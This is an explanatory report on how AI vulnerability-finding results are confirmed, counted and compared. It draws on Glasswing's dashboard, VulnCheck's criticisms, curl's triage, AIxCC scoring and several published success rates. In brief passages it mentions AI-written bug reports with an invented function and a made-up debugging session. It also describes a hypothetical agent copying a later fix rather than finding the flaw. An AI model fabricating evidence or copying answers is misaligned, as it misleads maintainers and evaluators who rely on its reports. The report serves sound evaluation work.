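Even when a system finds an unpublished flaw by itself, others may find it at the same time. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds complained that different people using the same tools were causing "enormous duplication" on the Linux security list, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. In April, Greg KH had reported on an Openwall-hosted mailing list that different groups were sending the kernel team the same issue within days, before it could merge a fix. Under the kernel's *security bugs* documentation, reporters should now treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, lists DNS server maintainers who seem to agree.

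An experiment by the company Echo seems to point the other way. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scan the same three projects. Echo removed repeats, false positives and other invalid reports, which reduced the 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model.

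Both observations can be true, because far more than three groups scan a project like Linux. Suppose 50 groups each independently have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. Any two groups will share few findings. But the chance that nobody finds the flaw is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰), and the chance that exactly one group does is about 20% (50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹). That leaves a 72% chance that the maintainers will receive at least two reports of it. If many groups use the same model, their findings are likely to overlap even more.

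A single scan understates what a model can find. In HoF-Bench, one scan found on average 68% of the CVEs that the same model found in four scans. Two models may therefore appear to find different flaws partly because each missed some that it would have found in another scan.

Evaluators should state what their totals count. Zhang and colleagues report that 76 successful combinations of agent and test conditions in MobileCyBench led to only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. They also list rediscovered CVEs separately from their 23 new findings. To measure new knowledge, an evaluator would count distinct flaws and exclude those the maintainers already knew about. A duplicate can still be good evidence of skill, and maintainers can learn from it that attackers may find the flaw too.

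### A variant of a patched flaw

Suppose the greeting server's developers publish the patch that adds the missing length check. A tester gives an agent the patch and the current code, and asks it to look for similar mistakes. The agent finds that another function copies the user's city into a small buffer without checking its length. It supplies a PoC that crashes the patched server over the network.

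The tester should search the CVE list, the project's public reports and any later changes to the code to decide whether the flaw is new. If none mentions the city function, the flaw is a zero-day, even though the type of mistake is familiar. It should also get its own CVE identifier, because the developers can fix it independently of the name check. If the long city had reached the original buffer by another path, the finding might instead have shown that the patch was incomplete. The tester should report the flaw quickly, since anyone else can show the same patch to a model, and should ask the maintainers whether they have already received a private report.

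The patch gave the agent a lot of help by showing it the type of mistake and an example of the faulty code, though not the location of the second flaw. The tester can measure how much this helped by running the agent again without the patch. If the agent finds the city flaw in eight of ten runs with the patch and one of ten without it, it is good at finding variants of a known flaw but much less reliable without an example to work from.

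The log should then show how the agent found the flaw. The agent may use the patch because the tester supplied it. It would probably search for similar copying code, notice the missing check and test a long city name. If it instead opened a later change in which the developers had already fixed the city function, it copied the answer. The flaw would also be a one-day if that change was public.

If the log shows that the agent genuinely searched, and nobody had already reported the flaw, it should count as a new vulnerability and towards the agent's score for finding variants. It should not count towards a success rate for agents that receive only the code.

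## Confirmation by reviewers and maintainers

When an AI system reports a new flaw in software that people use, there is no label or official fix to check the report against, so somebody has to triage it. AI companies call the findings that pass triage "confirmed", which can mean that an employee reproduced a crash or that the software's maintainers agreed that attackers could use the flaw.

### Who confirms a finding

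| Who | What they usually check | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **The finder's own staff** | Whether they can reproduce the problem | High totals make the system look good, but bad reports annoy maintainers |
| **A hired security firm** | Whether the bug is real and how severe it is | The finder pays the firm, but the firm loses credibility if maintainers keep rejecting its reports |
| **The maintainer** | Whether the bug breaks something the project means to protect, and how to fix it | Maintainers want safe users, but every confirmed vulnerability brings work and some embarrassment |
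| **A bounty programme** | Whether the report is valid, new and within the programme's rules | The programme pays for valid reports, so it has a reason to be strict, while reporters have a reason to send as many as they can |
| **A CVE issuer** | Whether there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a named product | The issuer often makes the software, but refusing may only lead somebody else to issue the identifier |

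Maintainers are usually in the best position to say whether a bug is a vulnerability, because they know what the project promises and how people use it. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers assessed reports. They tested any code that came with a report and questioned the reporter. If the report seemed valid, they worked out what triggered the bug and what it could lead to. They then agreed on a severity and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem. Assessing a report could take anything from hours to several days, and only a small fraction of reports turned out to be valid.

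The method works less well if the reporter doesn't understand the report. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that many reporters could no longer answer maintainers' follow-up questions. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once.

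A merged fix is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a maintainer's explicit verdict. Maintainers also fix ordinary bugs, and may accept a harmless extra check because that takes less time than arguing about it.

### What a CVE identifier shows

The CVE rules require only reasonable evidence, so an identifier doesn't prove that anyone can exploit the flaw. Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system codenamed MDASH to look for flaws in the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Cen Zhang, 2026) says the lab's 59 reports led to 33 CVE identifiers and 38 merged fixes. The researchers demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary user root access, so most of the flaws with identifiers had no such demonstration. Some of those flaws may still be exploitable.

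These figures also show why a missing identifier proves little. There were more fixes than identifiers, so some repaired flaws probably had none. Maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it, or the details may still be confidential. They may also publish a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a notice on the code-hosting site GitHub, with or without a CVE. The flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects have received 503 GHSAs and only 230 CVEs, so counting only CVEs would miss many of them.

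A maintainer who thinks a flaw is trivial cannot always stop it from getting a CVE identifier. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that the curl team discussed dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities. The team decided against this because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and somebody else would issue the identifiers instead.

Researchers who count CVEs have to deal with this uneven quality. The research group Epoch AI counts only CVEs from 21 notable organisations, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. This should make its totals more reliable, but it also excludes curl and thousands of other small projects.

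### Project Glasswing's projection

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Outsiders can check only the open-source work, because companies often fix flaws in their own products without publishing anything.

Anthropic's May update on the project gave results for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

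| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Candidates from the model** | 23,019 |
| **Candidates that the model rated high or critical** | 6,202 |
| **High or critical candidates that people had reviewed** | 1,752 |
| **Reviewed candidates that were real** | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| **Real ones that reviewers also rated high or critical** | 1,094 (62.4%) |

From these figures, Anthropic projected that the model had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities:

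6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

The calculation assumes that the 1,752 reviewed candidates are representative of the 4,450 that nobody had reviewed. Anthropic does not say that it chose them at random. Six outside firms did most of the reviews and Anthropic did a few itself. The reviewers may have begun with the candidates that the model rated critical, those with the clearest crashes or those in the most important projects, and any of these choices could make the reviewed candidates more or less likely to hold up than the rest. If the other 4,450 held up only half as often, the total would still be about 2,500 serious flaws.

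The projection leaves out flaws that the model rated medium or low but a reviewer would rate higher. But it can count a flaw twice if the model reported it twice, and it includes flaws that others had already reported. It therefore estimates the number of correct, serious reports better than the number of distinct new vulnerabilities.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic tracks its findings on a public dashboard. The table combines the counts Anthropic (2026) published there on 2 November with the definitions in its *About this dashboard* (2026).

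| Stage | Count | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| **Reviewed** | 6,376 | An outside firm has examined the finding |
| **Confirmed valid** | 6,009 | The firm judged the bug real |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 | Anthropic or a firm has sent the report |
| **Acknowledged** | 3,635 | The maintainer has responded |
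| **Patched upstream** | 629 | The project has released a fix since receiving the report |

Firms have reviewed 6,376 candidates, 17% of the total, and 6,009 of those were true positives, a rate of 94.2%. This rate doesn't cover most of the reports that maintainers receive, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly, without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as true positives. "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, such as bugs outside the project's threat model or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Many such bugs are not vulnerabilities, so the 94.2% is best read as the share of reviewed findings that were real bugs. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take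 a long time to appear.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Until it can safely publish the details of a finding, it lists only a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full text. Any change to the text would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten them since it listed the hash. Comparing hashes doesn't establish that the finding was correct.

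### VulnCheck's objections

The best-known critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, published on 9 November 2026, he compared the ledger with its state two months earlier.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Total findings** | 26,153 | 37,966 |
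| **Entries in the ledger** | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| **Marked fixed** | 202 | 217 |
| **Marked withdrawn** | 245 | 419 |
| **Marked duplicate** | 2 | 1,654 |
| **True-positive rate** | 91.4% | 94.2% |

(One of VulnCheck's own tables puts the November duplicates at 1,670, but only 1,654 fits the ledger's total.)

Garrity argues that fixes have almost stopped, and that a rising true-positive rate is odd when Anthropic marks far more findings as duplicates or withdrawn than as fixed. VulnCheck also takes the duplicates as a sign that others found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was waiting to report them.

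The point about fixes is overstated. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found that the 217 fixes are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the dashboard counts 629 patched flaws. Garrity's earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), gave the dashboard's count at the time as 421. By that measure, maintainers have patched 208 more flaws since September rather than 15. Even so, they have patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

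VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of its own findings. If others already knew about the bug, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. Garrity's September post provides better evidence of delay, identifying 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

More than a fifth of the ledger's entries repeat another entry, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had already reported many of these, so some maintainers had presumably received the same bug more than once. Anthropic stopped counting the duplicates in November and gives this as the main reason the number of reported findings has fallen since October.

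Duplicates can't lower the true-positive rate, because Anthropic counts them as valid. The rate's rise also calls for caution because valid findings increased by more than reviewed findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that on 26 August the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings, of which 4,576 were valid. By November, the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the valid total by 1,433. New reviews alone can't produce that result, so Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the reviewed total. There may be a good explanation, such as a firm reproducing a bug at the second attempt, but Anthropic's list of changes to the dashboard doesn't include one. The rate was already above 90% in August, so the discrepancy casts more doubt on the rise than on the high rate itself.

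VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. This helps show how much danger the flaws posed in practice, but it is weak evidence of whether they were real, since attackers may ignore a flaw they could exploit, or maintainers may fix it first.

Both companies have commercial interests. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises it at the end of its September post, and Anthropic sells the models that found the flaws. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's criticisms in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

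### How curl's reports changed

Stenberg has dealt with AI-generated reports since long before Glasswing, and at first many of them were invented. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) analyse one. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the reporter's AI had made up the debugging session that appeared to show it. curl used to pay rewards for valid reports, but it ended this bounty programme on 1 February 2026, after the maintainers had spent months dismissing invented ones.

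Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have been practically gone since spring 2026. The end of curl's bounty may have helped by removing the reward for sending unchecked reports. But AI models were also improving quickly, and curl's experience doesn't show how much either contributed.

The maintainers' work is now harder because the new reports are usually accurate and often include a working demonstration. In September 2025 the maintainers received three or four reports a week. In October 2026 they received about ten a day over a weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October. All of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI in some way. A good report also takes longer to assess than an invented one, because the maintainers can't dismiss it at a glance.

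On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs to curl in a single email. OSS Scanner is a free, opt-in service that uses Anthropic's models to scan the code of open-source projects (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The maintainers reached a first verdict on all 45 supposed vulnerabilities within two weeks, and Stenberg published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

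| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | 5 | 11% |
| **Just a bug** | 36 | 80% |
| **Not a bug** | 3 | 7% |
| **Completely wrong** | 1 | 2% |

VulnCheck had questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, citing an interim count in which curl decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. The final figures seem to partly support both sides. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified real problems, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2% for real bugs, but only five were vulnerabilities by curl's standard.

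The 11% is not a reliable estimate for all of Glasswing, because no outside firm had reviewed these reports and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Findings with higher ratings would probably be confirmed more often. The share of curl reports that described real bugs has also not always been this high. In an earlier test in May, Mythos Preview reported five findings as confirmed, and the maintainers concluded that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

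curl's standard has also become stricter. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of its vulnerability reports turned out to be just bugs. The maintainers have since raised the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year ago. Stenberg wants to decline more reports that describe no realistic harm. Examples include odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and failures that occur every time, so that any programmer using curl would notice them immediately.

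Overworked maintainers may have a reason to reject reports, since a vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE as well as a fix. Stenberg says that the flood of reports prompted curl's recent policy changes. But curl has also made its verdicts easier to check. Since 26 October it has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that each report first receives a tag inviting anyone to comment. If the maintainers decide that it is not a vulnerability, anyone with a convincing argument can get them to reconsider. Public reports also let attackers read about flaws before users have a fix, so curl still handles serious reports privately.

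### When the flaw is real but the severity is wrong

A false finding and a wrong severity rating are different errors. In Anthropic's May figures, 165 of the 1,752 reviewed findings were false, and another 493 were real but less severe than the model had claimed. Combining the two would give an error rate of 38% and hide the fact that exaggerated severity was three times as common as a false finding. Maintainers still need to know about a real flaw with an exaggerated rating, although the rating may distract them from something more urgent. A rating that is too low can do more harm, because a dangerous flaw may go unfixed for weeks while maintainers deal with trivial ones.

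By November, Anthropic could compare the model's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88% of them. The model's rating was higher for 169 findings and lower for 56. Its "critical" ratings were the least reliable, because the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 and rated most of the others "high".

Of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical in the November data, compared with 69% in May. The models may have improved, but selection probably explains part of the difference. The November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so a finding that a firm downgraded to "low" is less likely to be included.

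Maintainers tend to give findings lower severity ratings than Claude does. Garrity's September post reports that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and that the model doesn't have access to during its assessment. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the model's ratings more useful to those maintainers.

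The source of these disagreements is hard to find because Anthropic publishes only the final ratings. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* criticises it for leaving out the CVSS metrics behind them. Suppose a model rates the overflow in the greeting server "critical" and a maintainer rates it "medium". They may disagree about the attacker's access, because the model assumed that strangers could reach the server and the maintainer knows that a password protects it. Or they may agree on access but disagree about whether the overflow could do more than crash the server, which a test could settle. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from them which disagreement it was.

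### Filtering findings before maintainers see them

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tested a way to take most of this work off maintainers. In a pilot with MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 describes the process in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026):

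1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the proposed fix.

The manual checks took about two days per project on average. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes were much quicker to handle. At the old pace, the six projects would have spent 1,000 to 2,000 hours reading 2,000 unfiltered findings. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended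 on how much time maintainers had.

The pilot is good evidence that filtering saves maintainers time, but weaker evidence of accuracy. The 44 flaws without a fix may be false, disputed or not yet dealt with. The published figures also don't show how many real vulnerabilities the filters discarded. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

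Few projects can count on seven outside researchers, so some ask reporters to do the checking. In April 2026 Willy Tarreau proposed rules for AI-assisted reports to the Linux kernel. Under these rules, which also cover length and formatting, reporters should include a reproducer (a program or set of steps that triggers the bug) that they have tested, and describe only an impact that they have verified. Tarreau argued that unchecked reports often speculate about impact and waste maintainers' time, but that reports are usually good enough if the reporter has verified both the problem and the proposed fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman approved the change in a reply on 27 April 2026, calling it a "nice addition". curl's disclosure policy similarly asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text, which curl says adds to maintainers' daily burden.

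The two kernel requirements guard against different errors. Requiring a tested reproducer would have stopped the invented reports that curl used to receive. It would have stopped far fewer of the 45 reports from OSS Scanner, which came with reproducers and mostly described real bugs. The requirement to verify the impact matters more for reports like those, because a reporter would have to either show what an attacker could gain or call the problem an ordinary bug.

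OpenSSF (2026) published a guide in October for developers who search their own code with AI. It recommends using one step to find possible vulnerabilities and a separate one to confirm them because, according to OpenSSF, an agent doing both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. The guide then advises developers to remove duplicates, validate the remaining findings and decide which to fix first.

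The guide also warns developers never to trust AI-written patches blindly, because they often treat a symptom or introduce a new flaw. For example, the one report that curl judged completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described.

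## Why success rates from different studies are hard to compare

A success rate depends on what the researchers count as success and what total they divide by. In an invented example, an AI system examines an old release of a mail server and reports 100 flaws, each with a proof of concept (PoC). The developers have since fixed the flaws they knew about, so testers can try each PoC on both the old release and a fixed version.

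| Standard | Findings that meet it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviewer finds the report plausible** | 80 | 80% |
| **The PoC crashes the server** | 50 | 50% |
| **The crash disappears on the fixed version** | 40 | 40% |
| **The flaw is within the project's threat model** | 30 | 30% |
| **An attacker gains something on a normally installed server** | 12 | 12% |

All five rates are correct, and the system's developer could advertise any of them. A rival whose PoCs cause crashes in 45 cases out of 100 does worse than this system on crashes, but its 45% would look better than this system's 30%, which is measured by a different standard.

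A finding can also meet a later standard and fail an earlier one. Suppose eight of the 30 flaws within the threat model are missing permission checks, which never crash the server, and testers have exploited five of them. A study that dropped each finding at the first test it failed would exclude all eight at the crash test and report that at most 7% of the findings were exploitable, not 12%.

The denominator also affects the success rate. If the system reports only the findings that cause a crash, 22 of the remaining 50 are within the threat model. Its success rate by that standard rises from 30% to 44%, although it reports eight fewer vulnerabilities.

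### How AIxCC priced different kinds of evidence

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) gave points for several kinds of evidence. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final's 48 scored challenges, which used 24 open-source projects in C and Java and contained 63 known flaws of 34 CWE types. The organisers had planted most of the flaws by hand.

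AIxCC's *Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) sets the prices.

| Submission | Most points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof of vulnerability** | 2 | An input that causes a reproducible crash |
| **Patch** | 6 | A fix that stops every collected proof for at least one known flaw and passes the project's tests |
| **Assessment** | 1 | A correct verdict on whether a scanner's alert is real |
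| **Bundle** | 7 | Correct links between the proof, patch and alert for one flaw |

A wrong link in a bundle loses points. The other three point values fall steadily to half by the deadline, which rewards speed. According to Cen Zhang and colleagues, the point values reflect how much work each submission saves a developer, which is why a patch is worth three times as much as a proof.

The organisers also multiplied each team's total on a challenge by a measure of its accuracy:

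Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. A team that is right half the time gets 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 of its points, a loss of about 6%. At *r* = 0.4 the loss is 13%, and at *r* = 0.1 it is 66%. (Some plain-text copies of the guide turn the exponent into an ordinary 4, but only the fourth power gives these published reductions of 6% and 13%.)

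The formula is lenient, with a penalty of only 6% when half of a system's reports are wrong. A maintainer would probably object more strongly to that error rate. Because *r* also covers patches, assessments and bundles, it isn't the precision of the system's findings. It excludes duplicate proofs that work and patches that build but fail the project's tests.

The final scores show how much the prices mattered.

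| Team | Points from proofs | Points from patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team Atlanta** | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| **Trail of Bits** | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| **Theori** | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| **Fuzzing Brain** | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| **Shellphish** | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| **42-b3yond-6ug** | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| **Lacrosse** | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug would have come second instead of sixth if only proofs had counted. It lost most of its patch points to a software error in how it submitted patches. Theori would have come second overall without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. Trail of Bits and Theori also stopped scoring partway through, probably because one challenge produced about a terabyte of compiled files and their systems ran out of disk space. A low score may therefore reflect an outage more than an inability to find flaws, though a high score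 is still good evidence that a system worked.

DARPA's headline figure for AIxCC is that the teams found 86% of the competition's vulnerabilities, but slides from the results presentation give 54 out of 70, or 77%. DARPA probably used a different denominator, since 54 out of 63 is 86%. Both figures combine the discoveries of seven systems, so neither can be compared with the success rate of a single system. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 according to the slides and 25 according to Cen Zhang and colleagues.

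Like a proof, a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Cen Zhang and colleagues later gave the 63 flaws to two general-purpose repair agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, using a model from February 2025. Among the patches that passed all the automatic checks, experts found mistakes in 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. Current models may do better, but a study that counts patches should still report whether anyone read them.

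### A common scale for published claims

AIxCC could set its own rules because it ran its own contest. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland tried to make claims others had published comparable by rating each one on three scales.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Correctness (C) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Contributes nothing | Most results are wrong | – |
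| **1** | Advises a person who does the work | Most results hold up | The developer's own report |
| **2** | Carries out steps that a person specifies | Results hold up as often as an expert's | A report with details that others can check |
| **3** | Runs the whole task, but needs a person to prepare the target or help when it gets stuck | As good as an expert, on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years | Confirmation by an independent party |
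| **4** | Completes the task on a given target without help | – | – |
| **5** | Also chooses its own targets and works for long periods | – | – |

A system gets credit for a level of autonomy only if most of its results at that level hold up. Having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower the level. Where nobody has published a success rate for human experts, Lbath and colleagues set the expert rate at about 90%.

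On this scale, correctness means precision, as judged by the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer. Lbath and colleagues leave out recall because nobody can measure it on real software. Precision also indicates how much checking the results still need, but a system can reach the expert level by reporting very little.

AI agents did much of the rating, so their agreement with people matters. Two authors first rated 16 combinations of task and access tier (how widely available a system is) themselves, and their autonomy levels matched the AI pipeline's in only 10. They then wrote down their scoring preferences, and the pipeline rated everything again. This time they agreed with it on 15 of the 16, and on 107 of the 119 dated claims that they kept. The improvement is partly circular, because the pipeline was following their preferences and they were reviewing its answers instead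 of rating from scratch. The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the claims that both rated (Cohen's kappa 0.83), which suggests that trained readers can apply the autonomy scale consistently. Correctness needed more judgement, because 25 claims had no published rate and the authors had to infer the category from other evidence, such as merged fixes.

Evidence grades can mislead because studies define the same label differently. Lbath and colleagues (2026) use E1 for their weakest grade, which means that the developer reported the result, whereas Chen's 2026 audit of published demonstrations uses it for strict confirmation. A reader who applied Chen's definition to Lbath and colleagues' grades would mistake a company's unsupported claim for a carefully tested result. Writing the grade out in words is safer.

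### Where four published rates come from

Lbath and colleagues use the success rates of four systems, among others, to track AI's progress over time at finding software flaws. Each of the four rates was obtained in a different way.

| System | Rate | Who confirmed it | Out of how many | On what code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XBOW** | 72% | Bug-bounty programmes | 886 closed reports | Companies' live web applications |
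| **RepoAudit** | 94% | Maintainers, who confirmed or fixed the bugs | Not given by Lbath and colleagues | Software projects with active maintainers |
| **Aikido Attack** | 96% | The security firm Doyensec | About 51 findings | Two open-source web applications |
| **Open-weight harness** | 94.5% | AI reviewers and PoC tests | About 53 findings per run | One web gateway in TypeScript |

XBOW sells an automated penetration tester, a system that attacks applications to find their weak points. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* lists the outcomes of its reports to HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties: 130 resolved, 303 triaged, 208 duplicates, 209 "informative" and 36 not applicable. The 72% counts the first three groups as genuine:

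(130 + 303 + 208) / 886 = 72%

If duplicates don't count as successes, the rate falls to 49%. The rate could also be higher, because XBOW says many of the informative reports described flaws in classes or third-party software that the programme's rules excluded. If every informative report described a real flaw, the rate would be 96%. The success rate for the same 886 reports could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 96%, depending on whether success means a new discovery, a valid report or a real flaw.

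XBOW's staff also reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. The 72% therefore measures the system and its reviewers together. The company says programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but this doesn't fit its own figures.

RepoAudit, an agent that checks whole code repositories, gives the least detail about its 94% success rate. That rate refers to bugs that maintainers confirmed or fixed, so the share that were vulnerabilities may be lower.

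Aikido's rate comes from a direct comparison with XBOW. Carettoni and Trummer report in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* that Doyensec picked two applications at random from 442, checked every finding by hand and had a second person review the verdicts. Aikido paid for the study and had a say in its constraints, but did not collect or present the results. According to Aikido, Doyensec confirmed 49 of its findings, with a false-positive rate of 4%, and 31 of XBOW's, with a rate of 3%. Those rates amount to about two false findings for Aikido and one for XBOW, too few to rank them by precision.

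XBOW has a success rate of 72% from the bounty programmes and about 97% from Doyensec. Its product may have improved in the months between, but the bounty programmes also judged reports by their own rules, while Doyensec checked whether the findings were legitimate. We therefore can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from the product.

The test also shows that precision is a poor guide to recall. The two tools had only three findings in common, according to Aikido's own comparison, so the applications contained at least 49 + 31 − 3 = 77 real flaws. Aikido found at most 64% of the real flaws and XBOW at most 40%. Aikido attributes its lead to having the source code, but Carettoni and Trummer say they uploaded the source code for XBOW as well. They gave XBOW only one account because it did not support tests with several users, and they acknowledge that it may have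 missed some authentication flaws as a result.

The open-weight rate comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on one web gateway whose flaws were not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest share of false security reports, 5.5%, and Minimax-M3 the highest, 34.5%. The best of 24 results probably overstates how well DeepSeek would do on new code, because some of its lead is likely to be luck.

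Each model first rejected its own findings that it judged false. A model from a different family then reviewed the rest, and PoC tests were used to try to confirm them. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted unresolved findings as false, which makes their rate stricter than most. But of the 1,232 reports that models explicitly rejected in their self-checks, later review judged 680 to be true, although many of these repeated findings that the same model had kept. DeepSeek found only about 50 security flaws per run, of the 265 that the 24 combinations found in total.

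No maintainer judged these findings as a whole. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that a maintainer might accept some of the risks or already prevent them with protections outside the code. The order of the four rates therefore does not show which system is best. A bounty programme may reject a real flaw because its rules exclude it, while an AI reviewer may accept a finding that the maintainer would not call a vulnerability.

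Success rates would still be hard to compare if studies counted only released fixes. Lbath and colleagues found that 12% of XBOW's 1,060 reports had led to released fixes, compared with 94% of the 87 from Google's Big Sleep. But XBOW had sent its reports in bulk and many were still awaiting a decision, whereas Big Sleep sends a small number of selected reports.

### Which comparisons are sound

The table compares the main studies on the design choices that affect their success rates. "Known flaws" means that the researchers knew about the flaws before the test.

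| Study | Threat model | Classes | Evidence required | Help given | Denominator | Confirmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChainVul** | Not tested | Mixed | Explanation that matches the known cause | Code, preselected for plain models | 1,000 known flaws | GPT-5.5 |
| **CyberGym** | Anyone who controls the harness's input | Mostly memory errors | Crash that disappears on the fixed version | Code and description | 1,507 known flaws | Automatic test |
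| **AIxCC** | Anyone who controls the harness's input | 34 types in C and Java | Reproducible crash (for proofs) | Code, harnesses and often the change to inspect | 63 known flaws | Organisers' tests |
| **Chen's audit** | Taken from each CVE | Mixed | Matching behaviour, benign control and patched version | Finished scripts | 102 published demonstrations | Chen |
| **AnonVul** | User without the necessary permission | Business logic | Forbidden effect in a running application | Disguised application, sometimes with code | Attempts on 132 known flaws | Hidden oracle |
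| **Antiproof** | Outsider, inferred from documentation | Most commonly exploited classes | New capability on a deployed system | Code and documentation | 17,574 candidates | Automatic oracle |
| **Galea Curmi and Wilde** | Attacker who can reach the flaw | Any in one gateway | Code review and PoC test | Code and a list of flaw types | Findings the model kept | Other AI models |
| **XBOW** | Each bounty programme's rules | Web flaws | Accepted report | Live application, no code | 886 closed reports | Bounty programmes |
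| **Carettoni and Trummer** | Outsider or logged-in user | Web flaws | Manual check | Code and test accounts | About 51 and 32 findings | Doyensec |
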